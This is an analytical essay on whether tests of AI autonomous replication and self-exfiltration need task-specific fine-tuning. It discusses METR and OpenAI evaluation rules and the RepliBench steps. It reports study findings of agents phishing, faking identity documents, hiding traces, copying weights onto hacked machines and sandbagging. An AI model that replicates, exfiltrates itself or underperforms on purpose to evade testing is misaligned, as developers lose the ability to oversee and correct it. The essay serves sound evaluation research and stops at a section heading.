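# Fine-tuning in tests of autonomous replication and self-exfiltration: does the threat model make it unnecessary?

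## Autonomous replication, self-exfiltration and fine-tuning as a way of testing

AI developers and a few outside organisations test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Some of these tests address loss of control by checking whether a model could set up copies of itself on machines its developer does not run, pay for those machines, and keep running there without human help. Researchers call this ability autonomous replication. Self-exfiltration means that a model copies itself to somewhere outside the control of its developer or host.

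A tester can run such a test on the model as it is, or can first fine-tune the model, which here means training it a little further on similar tasks so that poor preparation cannot explain a low score. Fine-tuning takes expert time, computing power and a degree of access to the model that outside testers do not always get, so it matters whether a given test needs it.

Whether these tests need fine-tuning depends largely on the threat model, which states who or what causes the harm, with what resources and by which steps. In misuse risk, a person uses the model to cause harm. Fine-tuning is easy to justify here because someone who wants a model's help with a weapon may also be able to train the model, in which case a test without that training would understate the help available to them. In autonomy risk, the model carries out the harmful actions itself, without needing a person at each step.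 Autonomous replication is mostly an autonomy risk, though a person could also start it deliberately.

### Weights, fine-tuning and elicitation

Training a model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, which training adjusts repeatedly. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further. People who have access to a model only through a website or programming interface can train it only if the developer offers that as a service.

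A developer first trains a language model on a huge body of text and then fine-tunes it. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in this order, and the fine-tuning made the model's answers more like those that human raters preferred (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). Bengio and colleagues' definition of fine-tuning covers both adapting a model to a specific task and making it more useful in general. Released assistants have normally had the general kind already. The dispute is over task-specific fine-tuning, in which the tester trains the model on tasks resembling those in the test.

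Fine-tuning is commonly done in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning needs somebody who can produce good examples of the task, and the trainer adjusts the weights so that the model's output comes closer to them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires only a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, but the model has to do well occasionally so that there is something to reward.

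Very little training is sometimes enough to bring out a model's hidden skills. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested models that had been made to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations often brought the skills back without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow field. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. These skills were hidden deliberately, and abilities that stay hidden for natural reasons may respond differently.

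A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used a typical design in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, their 2023 study of agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. The scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of permitted actions. The model writes out some reasoning and then an action, such as a command-line instruction. The scaffolding carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts it for the next action.

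Released models also refuse some requests, and a refusal isn't evidence that the model can't do the task. Testers therefore like to use a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing the harmful ones. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations for AI companies, treats helpful-only access as the minimum that outside evaluators should get and good fine-tuning access as a bonus. Because a helpful-only model is produced by training, a tester who does no fine-tuning may still be relying on fine-tuning that the developer did.

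Elicitation is whatever a tester does to bring out a model's full ability, including the use of prompts, tools, scaffolding, helpful-only versions and fine-tuning. Without it, a test can miss an ability the model has. Suppose a tester asks a model to find a file on a server, using scaffolding that accepts a command only when it stands alone on a line after the word "Bash". The model writes the right command every time, but in the middle of a paragraph, so the command never runs and the tester records a failure. The tester then fine-tunes the model on fifty short transcripts that have correctly placed commands but nothing to do with finding files, and the model passes. The model already had the skill to find the file, and the training only changed its formatting.

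In its elicitation guidelines, the testing organisation METR (2024) calls a failure "spurious" if a little training, a bug fix or a change to the scaffolding removes it and the same remedy works on almost any other task. Its examples include bad formatting and a model's false statement that it cannot use the internet. METR contrasts these with "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, which have no obvious fix. It presents the categories as informed guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

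Training is only one way to fix a spurious failure. When GPT-4 repeatedly failed to print the results of its Python code, Kinniment and colleagues added an instruction to print them. So a tester can accept that elicitation matters a great deal and still doubt that it has to include fine-tuning. In its overview of its testing resources, however, METR expected that testers could probably get much better performance from agents than it had, especially with access to the weights or a more flexible fine-tuning service.

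### The steps of autonomous replication

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, worked backwards from a successful replication to the abilities it requires. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, the set of tests that came out of this, has four parts:

1. Obtain money and computing power. The model has to earn or steal money, then rent machines or get them in some other way. In one test task it must open an account with Amazon's cloud service, including simulated checks by email and text message. In another it must fake a selfie and a matching identity card to get past the check that a financial company makes on new customers.
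2. Get hold of the weights. If they sit behind security measures, the model has to defeat these and move a very large file to another server.
3. Install and run a copy. This means loading the weights onto a suitable machine, starting the software that serves them, and starting the scaffolding as well, because weights without scaffolding only answer prompts. The most demanding version of the task requires the copy to make a further copy.
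4. Persist. The copy has to keep its access to the machine and stay out of human control for a long time.

Older papers use the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) because Kinniment and colleagues also required an agent to recognise when a strategy was failing and switch to another. A model that fails tests of the separate steps probably cannot replicate, but the AI Security Institute acknowledges that a model that passes them all might still fail to combine the steps.

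Self-exfiltration, in which a model gets its own weights off servers that the developer or host controls, is one way of taking the second step. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, discussed the danger in a 2023 post, excerpted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration*. His rule of thumb was that a company controls a model if the model runs on the company's servers. Once a copy runs elsewhere, the company depends on the goodwill of whoever owns the machines, and the loss of control is probably permanent because copies and backups are easy to make. Leike wrote that a model might leave against its developer's intent or because somebody inside or outside the company instructed it to.

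Replication does not always require self-exfiltration. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and theft also puts weights outside the developer's control before the model has done anything. Kinniment and colleagues therefore left exfiltration out of their definition of ARA. They wanted a threshold that would remain meaningful after a leak or theft, when the model might have access to its own weights and criminals could fine-tune it to bring out more of its abilities.

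It also matters whose weights the model copies. Installing a public model on a rented server takes systems administration skills. A closed model with those skills may still have no path to its own weights, because the agent's commands run on one machine while the weights sit on another, behind the developer's security. Tests often use a public model as a stand-in. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI reported on GPT-4o's ability to take the actions "required for self-exfiltration". One task was to load an open-source language model, given access to a cloud account. GPT-4o completed none of the replication tasks in 100 trials, though in some runs it started a web server of the right form with no language model behind it. Success would have shown that GPT-4o could install a model, but not whether it could get its own weights past OpenAI's defences.

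Using a stand-in also changes the outcome, because an agent that installs another model's weights leaves behind a copy of that model, with that model's abilities. The Decoder reported in *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* that, in a 2026 experiment by the security lab Palisade Research, open-weight models copied their own weights to the machines they broke into. Claude and GPT models in the experiment could not access their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen, an open-weight model.

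### The tests of 2023

Testing for autonomous replication goes back to GPT-4. Before releasing the model in March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR. OpenAI reported the findings in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on risks and tests published with the model. ARC put GPT-4 into a simple loop in which it could run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account for a language model service, could make more money, set up copies and make itself harder to stop. A copy could be another instance of the program calling the same service, so no weights had to leave OpenAI. A separate task did involve setting up an open-source model on a new server. Other tasks were to carry out a phishing attack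 on a particular person, hide traces on the current server, and hire human workers online for small jobs.

ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication. OpenAI cautioned that ARC had not tested the final model, which had a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and in some cases solved problems better. ARC also could not fine-tune the versions it had, and OpenAI wrote that task-specific fine-tuning might change the result. OpenAI said ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge GPT-4's abilities in this area. The demand for fine-tuning therefore dates back to the first use of the test. OpenAI justified it by the possible difference in performance, and did not say who would do the training outside a laboratory.

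Kinniment and colleagues at ARC published a fuller study later that year. They built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each twelve tasks. The easiest was to search a computer's files for a password. Harder tasks included installing the open-source model GPT-J on a rented server, phishing a student's university login (with the student's consent), and fine-tuning another open model, LLaMA, to handle longer texts. ARC considered all twelve easier than real replication.

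The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and got through many of the individual steps, but then failed when complications arose. The Claude agent, told to make sure that its scaffolding would always restart after a crash, wrote a restart script using a guess at the scaffolding's location. It then tested the script by trying to stop the scaffolding. If the real scaffolding had been on that machine, the agent would have shut itself down permanently.

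ARC did no fine-tuning here either, but it imitated one effect of it by hand. When an agent refused a task, a human overseer rewrote the refusal, for instance as a promise to make a plan, and let the model continue from there. One phishing run contained ten such refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions. The edits made up in part for the lack of a helpful-only model, but they could not supply skills that training might have added. Kinniment and colleagues limited their conclusion accordingly. They thought it "highly unlikely" that casual users without access to fine-tuning could bring these models close to ARA, but said their results put no bound on what agents built on further fine-tuned models could do.

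Appendix A of Kinniment and colleagues' paper gives some evidence that fine-tuning matters. The released GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned further for helpfulness and harmlessness, completed three more of the twelve tasks than the early version did. They call this a "possible example" of fine-tuning raising the relevant abilities, and they are right to be cautious. The study had 48 runs in all, one for each agent on each task, and OpenAI says the released model also differed from the early ones in other ways, including its longer context. The fine-tuning was also the general kind that models get before release. The result is therefore a good reason to test the released model instead of an early version, but much weaker evidence that testers should train the released model further on replication tasks.

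The measurements in both studies are out of date, since the models they tested are several generations old and agents have since copied working models from machine to machine in test networks. The reasoning about fine-tuning is less dated. Kinniment and colleagues had in mind a criminal who might fine-tune a model after stealing its weights. Without such a person, the model that might replicate is the one the developer has finished and deployed, with whatever abilities it has at the time. If nobody trains that model before it acts, it is unclear why a tester should.

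## The argument for testing autonomy without fine-tuning, in six premises

The case for testing autonomous replication without fine-tuning rests on six premises:

1. A test should allow for the improvements that the actor in the threat model could make to the model.
2. In misuse that actor is a person, who may fine-tune the model if they have its weights or a fine-tuning service.
3. In autonomy risk, the model that acts is the model that the tester examined.
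4. A test without fine-tuning shows the ability that the model would have when acting for itself.
5. The model's weights do not reach people who would train it to act autonomously.
6. The model cannot raise its own ability by self-training, that is, by changing its own weights or training a successor without a person directing the work.

If all six are true, leaving out task-specific fine-tuning does not understate autonomy risk.

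This version is a reconstruction of a shorter argument found in online discussion. The argument is that a model needs no fine-tuning test if customers can reach it only through a closed programming interface and the developer sells no fine-tuning, but that a model obviously needs one if criminals have its weights. Spelling out the premises lets readers check each one separately.

The conclusion is fairly narrow. A tester who accepts it can still use a helpful-only model, careful prompts and good scaffolding, and the developer's existing general fine-tuning stays in place. The conclusion also covers only whether a test understates the danger, not whether fine-tuning might make it overstate the danger. And fine-tuning will not fix test tasks that don't resemble real replication.

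### Who could improve the model

Premise 1 limits how much elicitation a tester needs to do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes elicitation as finding the score that a model would reach with about as much extra work as a motivated bad actor would put in, whether through fine-tuning, better prompts or more computation at the time of answering. Google DeepMind says that some further improvement is always possible, so a tester can't tell from the model itself when to stop. Testers could put in more effort than any likely attacker would, but Google DeepMind considers this probably too cautious and a poor use of effort. It leaves open how much effort is right.

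Unlimited training would also spoil the measurement. A model trained on a very large collection of virology papers will do better on a virology quiz, but the new score will be weak evidence of what it could do beforehand. Testers can avoid this by training the model only as much as a particular actor in the threat model would.

Google DeepMind's wording concerns a human adversary. Premise 1 extends the idea to threat models in which the actor is the model itself. If the actor cannot train the model, the test includes no allowance for training.

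When the threat is misuse, how much training a test should allow depends on the person's access to the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes attackers who can read and change the weights from those who can only upload data to a fine-tuning service and observe the results. Attackers who hold the weights can train the model without restrictions from the developer. When the developer runs a fine-tuning service, it can screen the data or limit the amount of training, so a test of what the service's customers could do should include those protections.

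*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, says that an attacker might train the model to stop refusing, or go further and train it in a dangerous field such as biology or cybersecurity. The researchers wanted to know what the most sophisticated attackers could achieve, so they used OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement learning methods. For cybersecurity, they also briefly tried supervised fine-tuning and scaffolding, which did very little. A tester who had tried only those two methods might have concluded that an attacker had little to gain from training.

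In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) turn premise 2 into a standard for misuse tests: testers must be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses of the model. Access to fine-tuning, or to a version without safety training, can give testers that advantage, but they lose it if the weights leak. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that the tests at the time met this standard. It is at least clear what meeting it would involve, since testers and attackers are both groups of people whose budgets and skills can be compared.

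### Why the conclusion needs premises 3 to 6

The conclusion about autonomy follows from premise 1 and premises 3 to 6. Premise 2 only explains why fine-tuning is normal in misuse tests. If even one of premises 3 to 6 is false, a test without fine-tuning can understate the risk.

Premise 3, "the model that acts is the model that the tester examined", makes more sense if read narrowly, as a claim about what developers and customers ordinarily do with a model. Read strictly, it would already rule out a thief who retrains the model and a model that retrains itself, which would make premises 5 and 6 redundant. Suppose a developer tests a model in March and then trains it for another two months on managing servers before releasing it. Nobody has stolen the model and it has hidden nothing, but the March score belongs to a less able model. The same thing happens if a customer uses the developer's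 fine-tuning service to make a better server administrator and then deploys it. In both cases somebody has done the task-specific training that the tester left out.

Premise 4 can fail without any change to the weights. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities in a standard test. (A buffer overflow is a common memory error that attackers can use to take over a program.) With new scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A tester with the old scaffolding would have badly underestimated the model. In a real replication attempt, the model might have days to write tools for itself, so its scaffolding could be better than the tester's.

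A model might also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. Fine-tuning is one proposed remedy. According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, it should work easily in some domains but is unlikely to work in others. Premise 4 therefore covers deliberate failures that look genuine, as well as genuine failures that better preparation would fix.

Premise 5 matters because autonomy risk can begin with a person. A thief could take a model's weights, train the model to rent servers and copy itself, start it, and walk away. The model would then earn money and make copies with nobody directing the individual steps, which is autonomy risk by the usual definition. But a human adversary would have fine-tuned the model, just as in misuse. The argument goes wrong if it treats whether someone trains the model beforehand and whether someone steers it afterwards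 as the same question. Theft does not always break the premise. A thief who only wants a free coding assistant has no reason to train the model for replication, although the stolen copy may pass to someone who does. For an open-weight model, the premise is hard to defend from the day of release, since the developer cannot control who downloads it.

Premise 6 fails if the model can do the training itself. Autonomous replication involves getting money and computing power, which training also requires. A model might fail a test of replication, succeed at an easier version of it, and use the machines it rented to train a more capable copy. The test score would then measure only the model's ability before that training, unless the testers had already trained it using at least as many resources as it could gather.

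If a premise fails, the tester no longer has a reason to rely on a score obtained without fine-tuning, and has to estimate how much training could add. The failure doesn't make the model dangerous, since the model might be so far from replicating that no thief could train it to do so.

### Two purposes of elicitation

The argument skips a step between "no human adversary" and "no fine-tuning", as a distinction by Joshua Clymer shows. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer defines a capability evaluation as a procedure meant to produce an upper bound on the score a model will reach, on some measure of harm, in a particular deployment. Elicitation is the part of the procedure that raises the model's performance to that bound, and it can serve two purposes.

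Human-bounding elicitation estimates an upper limit on what a human adversary could get a model to do through fine-tuning, scaffolding or other means. The developer has its own team stand in for the adversary, then compares the team's labour and skills with the adversary's to judge whether the limit holds. In Clymer's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone terrorists, and the team is probably larger and more skilled. The comparison is harder for a model with open weights, because no team can stand in for everyone who will work on the model in the coming years.

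Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on how dangerously the model might act by itself if something in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour that the test did not. The developer prepares a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the real one might, and tests that version instead.

Both purposes can call for the same fine-tuning. A tester might fine-tune a model on 200 transcripts of people setting up rented servers, then run a replication test. If the tester is worried about criminals, the training imitates what a criminal might do. If the tester is worried about the model acting alone, nobody in the threat model would do this training, but the tester does it because the model may already know how to set up a server without showing it.

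Removing the human adversary therefore removes only one of the two reasons to fine-tune. The other remains until somebody establishes premise 4, that the model is already performing at its full ability.

Clymer describes a way to defend that claim without task-specific fine-tuning. The developer lists the ways in which a model might underperform when a tester simply prompts it. His list includes sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating what a human would write instead of working out how best to do the task. The developer then argues that the training behind the helpful-only model would have removed most of these. For instance, if that training included some dangerous tasks, an aversion to harm would show up throughout it and the training would gradually remove the aversion. Sandbagging is harder to dismiss this way because a model might do it only on the few tests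 that matter most, so the developer needs separate evidence that it is unlikely, such as scores that rise smoothly from smaller models to larger ones. If that evidence is good enough, Clymer thinks that prompting a helpful-only model will probably be sufficient. He believed that the models of the time were not capable enough for such targeted sandbagging, but a developer would have to make that judgement again for each new model.

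Barnett and Thiergart draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the absence of a human adversary. They point out that a tester concerned with misuse can ignore any ability that no human can elicit, because no human will be able to use it. But a misaligned model acting alone might use abilities that its testers never found. Barnett and Thiergart therefore consider poor elicitation much more worrying for autonomous systems than for misuse. Carlsmith similarly says that sandbagging matters more for misaligned models than for misuse.

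This is a serious objection to premise 4, but it doesn't straightforwardly support fine-tuning, because a score after fine-tuning isn't a guaranteed ceiling on a model's ability either. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that fine-tuning can bring out abilities beyond what people know how to do. If a model could find a new type of security flaw, no one would have examples of it to train on. Clymer adds that a model may do a task worse when it copies the human way of doing it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training those agents on human transcripts could replace a method that suits them with one that doesn't.

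The objection is weaker for replication than for advanced hacking. People rent servers, install software and restart crashed programs every day, so a tester can collect good demonstrations of most of the steps. Fine-tuning on them would be a reasonable check on premise 4. But to get past a developer's security, a model might depend on a method that nobody has demonstrated.

### Two definitions of "capable"

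Premise 4 is a claim about what a model is able to do. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), a philosophical paper, gives such claims the general form "M is able to φ", where M is a model and φ is something it might do. Claims of this form are unclear because they don't specify how much preparation M gets first, which is what someone deciding whether to fine-tune has to settle.

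The same gap was a problem for Carlsmith (2023), in *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*. He hypothesizes that if a model that is not wildly superhuman is capable of a task, and people can check whether it has succeeded, then with rare exceptions they can get it to do the task using existing methods such as fine-tuning. His example is a computer that displays a blue banana only if somebody has hacked it. The owner does not know how to hack the computer, so cannot demonstrate the task, but can easily see whether a model has done it.

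A commenter under the essay objected that the hypothesis was false, true by definition or too vague, depending on what "capable" meant. Researchers had been defining the word in terms of fine-tuning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), for example, provisionally defines a model as capable of a task if people can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. The tuning may consist of better prompts or of training on a small amount of data. If "capable" means that a little fine-tuning works, then the claim that a little fine-tuning works on capable models is true by definition.

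The commenter also pointed out that the result of a test can depend on the fine-tuning budget. Suppose a developer spends $1,000 on fine-tuning, the model succeeds half the time, and the developer declares it incapable. The developer later spends $1 million, with a correspondingly larger dataset, and the model succeeds 95% of the time. It is unclear whether the developer was wrong about the original model or created a new one.

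Someone else in the thread replied with two definitions. The first is for models that cannot gradient hack, meaning they cannot behave in a way that stops training from changing them as intended. Such a model is capable of X if it would start doing X after fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations, at most about 1,000. The demonstrations can be hypothetical, as long as a team of people who knew how to do X could produce ones like them without tailoring them closely to the model. The second definition is for models that might be able to gradient hack and that behave as if they have goals. Such a model is capable of X if it would do X when that served its goals.

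The two definitions sometimes give different answers for the same model. Suppose a model has to rent a server from a company that accepts orders only in an unusual, unpublished format and rejects faulty orders without explanation. The model fails every time, and it would fail just as often if all its goals depended on getting the server. Fine-tuning on a thousand transcripts of successful orders would quickly teach it the format. The model is therefore capable of renting the server by the fine-tuning definition but not by the goals definition.

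A different problem arises when people don't know how to do the task. A model might be able to get past an identity check with a trick no human has thought of, but fail deliberately whenever it recognises a test. It would use the trick if its goals called for it, so it is capable by the goals definition. It may well be capable by the fine-tuning definition too, since that definition allows hypothetical demonstrations by people who know the trick. But a tester could not confirm this with real demonstrations, because no human knows the trick.

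The goals definition is better for autonomy risk because the danger lies in what the model would do of its own accord. This supports part of the argument. The person who proposed the definitions noted that a very expensive training run may well give a model new abilities, including ones it could not have used in an attempt to take over, however strongly motivated it was. A tester who counts those abilities is assessing a model that will not exist unless somebody repeats the training.

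But the goals definition is hard to turn into a test. A tester can't normally give a model a goal and be sure that the model has adopted it. Prompting a helpful-only model approximates this by replacing the goal with an instruction, and premise 4 amounts to the claim that this approximation is good enough. The definition also doesn't specify how much time or what resources the model has. A model whose goals depended on the server might spend a week looking for the format in leaked documents, or train itself on the company's error logs if it had any. What it "would do" then depends on how long it has and what it can pay for, which is again the subject of premise 6.

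### A worked example

A little notation helps to keep the cases apart. It does not come from the literature. Let C(a) be the set of changes that actor a can make to a model before the harm occurs, given a's access, money and skill. The set always includes making no change at all. Let s(c) be the score that the model would reach after change c if it performed at its full ability. The ability that matters for actor a is then

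R(a) = the highest value of s(c) over all changes c in C(a).

The model is dangerous in the hands of actor a, or acting as actor a, if R(a) reaches some threshold. Because the actor can always leave the model unchanged, R(a) is never lower than the unmodified model's score. More money or better access can raise R(a) but cannot lower it.

In these terms, premise 1 is that a test should measure R(a). When the actor is the model itself, premises 3, 5 and 6 together leave "no change" as the only member of C(a), so R(a) equals s(no change). Premise 4 is that the score the tester observes without fine-tuning also equals s(no change).

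Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds on 30% of the tasks in a replication test without modification, 45% after light fine-tuning, and 60% after an expensive run of reinforcement learning. The danger threshold is 50%. Assume for now that premise 4 holds, so the 30% score accurately measures what the unmodified model can do.

| Actor | Changes within reach | Relevant ability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
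| Misuser with a fine-tuning service | Light fine-tuning | 45% | Below the threshold |
| Unmodified model acting for itself | None | 30% | Below the threshold |
| Thief with the weights and a large budget | Light fine-tuning or the costly run | 60% | Dangerous |
| Self-training model | Whatever training it can pay for and carry out | 45% or 60% | Dangerous if it can manage the costly run |

The misuser is below the threshold because the service in this example offers only light training. If the same person had the weights and enough money, they would be in the thief's position. A thief who couldn't afford the costly run would reach only 45%. The verdict on the self-training model depends on how much computing power it can get and whether it is good enough at machine learning to use it.

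A tester who does no fine-tuning reports 30%, which is right for the unmodified model but too low for every other actor. A tester who fine-tunes lightly reports 45%, which is still too low for the thief. Only the costly run, which gives 60%, shows that the model can cross the threshold. However, if the weights are secure and the model cannot train itself, 60% overstates the ability of a model that will act at 30%. Testers therefore have to decide how much to fine-tune as well as whether to, and the answer depends on the actor.

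The table is based on the assumption that premise 4 is true. Without it, the same scores of 30% before fine-tuning, 45% after light fine-tuning and 60% after the costly run are consistent with three different levels of ability in the unmodified model. The light fine-tuning may only have cured formatting mistakes, of the kind METR calls spurious, that the model would have noticed and fixed while working on its own for several days. In that case, the unmodified model's real ability is 45%. Or the model may have been failing on purpose until the costly run put a stop to it, in which case its real ability was 60% all along and it is dangerous even if nobody trains it again. Or both rounds of training may have taught it things that it didn't know, in which case 30% was correct.

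One way to tell whether fine-tuning brought out an existing ability or taught a new one is to train the model on tasks that differ from those in the test. If the model still improves on the test, the training probably brought out an ability it already had, since it had little chance to learn the test tasks. Clymer describes this approach and its weakness, which is that the more the two sets of tasks differ, the easier it is for a model to do its best in training and still underperform in the test.

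## What developers and evaluators do, and the reasons they give

A developer that accepted the argument in full would fine-tune its models before testing them for biological or cyber misuse but not before testing them for replication, and would explain the difference by saying that replication involves no human attacker. OpenAI's and METR's published rules both differ from this. OpenAI ties fine-tuning to the access an attacker will have, but it wrote that rule for misuse and has no rule for replication. METR wrote its rules specifically for autonomous systems, and it asks for fine-tuning.

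### METR's protocol for autonomous systems

In 2024 METR published an example protocol for measuring whether a model could pose risks by acting autonomously. It covers systems that can carry out substantial harmful tasks from start to finish without people being the bottleneck, including systems that hire or manipulate people to help. The system doesn't have to escape or develop harmful goals of its own. METR says the instigator "can perfectly well be" a person who steals the weights, then prompts or fine-tunes the model to do the harmful tasks by itself. METR rejects premise 5 because it treats theft followed by fine-tuning as one way an autonomy risk can begin.

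Under METR's protocol, the tester tries to improve the agent through fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolding on a development set of tasks, then scores it on a separate test set. If the agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, the training may have taught it only the development tasks. METR also says that nobody should train the model on solutions to the test tasks. The tester has done enough when another team could no longer "rapidly and predictably" improve the test score.

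METR's elicitation guidelines, which accompany the protocol, give three reasons for measuring a model after some improvement:

- Somebody may modify the model, because the developer releases the weights, a thief takes them, or an employee has access to them.
- Users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to put a limit on what they might achieve.
- The developer may have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes this kind of cheating harder.

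In explaining the second reason, METR concedes that fine-tuning "is not a concern" if there are strong guarantees against exfiltration. This concession comes close to the argument for testing without fine-tuning, but it covers only people who might obtain the weights. An outside tester who suspects the developer of rigging the model still has a reason to fine-tune it, even if the weights are secure.

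METR also asks every tester to do at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. A developer may already have done this in its general training, particularly if it sells the model as a coding agent. Beyond that minimum, testers can try to fix a particular weakness with either training or better scaffolding. The protocol therefore doesn't always require task-specific fine-tuning, though METR expects testers to consider it.

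### Counting failures instead of training them away

METR's guidelines divide failures into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs, and treat each kind differently. For example, a failure is spurious if the agent stops halfway through a task to wait for approval that nobody will give, but real if the agent cannot use information from much earlier in its transcript on a long task.

Tradeoffs are failures that are easy to fix on one task, but the fix may cause trouble on others. METR's example is an agent that checks every step so carefully that it uses up its budget of text before finishing. Telling it to hurry would help on that task, but might lead to careless mistakes on tasks that need checking.

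When a spurious failure appears in the final test, the tester can fix its cause and run the task again, correct the agent's mistake by hand and let it continue, or count the run as a success. The tester tries in good faith to fix real failures on the development set, but counts any that appear in the final test as failures. The tester can treat tradeoffs as spurious, or work on them beforehand and accept the ones that remain.

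A tester can count a spurious failure as a success instead of training the model to avoid it. Because the failure is easy to remove, this gives roughly the result that the model would have achieved after training.

Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts to install a language model on a rented server. It succeeds in 8. In 5 it stops to wait for approval, in 3 it runs out of budget while checking its work, and in 4 it misunderstands how much memory the model needs. The raw success rate is 40%. Counting the 5 attempts that stopped for approval (spurious failures) as successes raises the rate to 65%, and also counting the 3 that ran out of budget (tradeoffs) raises it to 80%. The 4 attempts that misjudged the memory requirement still count as failures.

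This shortcut can overstate the agent's ability. An agent that stopped to wait for approval might also have made the memory mistake if it had kept going. Evaluators could check this by correcting the first mistake and letting the agent continue, though that takes some extra work.

The shortcut can also understate what training would achieve, because it makes no allowance for real failures that training might fix. For example, a thief with a large budget might be able to train the model to estimate memory correctly. The shortcut is therefore better suited to doubts about premise 4, that poor preparation may have hidden an existing ability, than to doubts about theft.

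It also depends on recognising spurious failures. METR expects an attentive person without specialist knowledge to be able to spot and correct them, and expects the same mistake to recur in the same direction. If a model deliberately made a plausible technical error, the failure would probably be classed as "real". METR suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the testers can find a hidden ability.

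An outsider can check the testers' decisions, which is an advantage over training. METR asks testers to explain why each imperfect run fell short, so that a third party can compare the explanation with the transcript. The testers also have to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong.

METR's example scoring system gives an idea of how much these decisions can matter. It groups tasks by how long they take a person, with level *k* covering tasks of 4^*k* to 4^(*k*+1) minutes. The tester works out the average success rate at each level and adds these rates together to get a total, *L*. The agent's time horizon in hours is then

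H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds on all tasks at level 0, on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four levels, and on none of the longest tasks. These rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. If half its failures at level 3, where tasks take one to four hours, were spurious, counting those as successes would raise its success rate there from 50% to 75% and its horizon to about 2.4 hours. An increase of *d* in the total multiplies the horizon by 4^*d*, so reclassifying a modest number of failures can move an agent across a threshold.

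Testers can also allow for fine-tuning by adjusting the score afterwards. METR asks developers to adjust it for any further improvement that the threat model makes plausible. In METR's example, a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights has to consider what other people might train the model to do. Such an adjustment could replace a training run if there is good evidence of how much that training usually adds to the score.

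### OpenAI's rule for misuse

In its first set of rules for dangerous abilities, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI said it would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", as quoted by ailabwatch in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the later version. The commentary says OpenAI ignored the part about fine-tuning, but gives no examples. The promise was about misuse, although OpenAI also had a category called Model Autonomy at the time.

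The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a more flexible rule. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model, so it uses the model's strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolding available. It adjusts this effort to the access it expects attackers to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

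This is premise 1 applied to misuse. It implies that OpenAI would not normally need to fine-tune a closed model for a misuse test unless it planned to offer customers fine-tuning. OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss is consistent with the rule.

In a separate section on the scope of testing, OpenAI treats offering fine-tuning for an existing model, or releasing its weights, as a change in deployment that may require a new assessment. Theft also changes who has access, but without a decision by OpenAI. The framework addresses theft mainly through security requirements, so a test result that assumes outsiders can't get the weights is reliable only if that security works.

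How the rule applies to autonomy is less clear. OpenAI describes its elicitation as an approximation of what "threat actors attempting to misuse the model" could achieve, which does not cover a model acting for itself. Under the six-premise argument, tests for that case would leave out fine-tuning, but OpenAI does not make that argument in the framework.

Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI does distinguish the two threats when it chooses safeguards, considering malicious users separately from a misaligned model that causes harm autonomously. One claim it may use to show that a misaligned model is safe is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. A developer that relies on this claim has to be confident that its tests have not missed such an ability, so a rule on elicitation for autonomy would be useful here.

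### Replication as a research category

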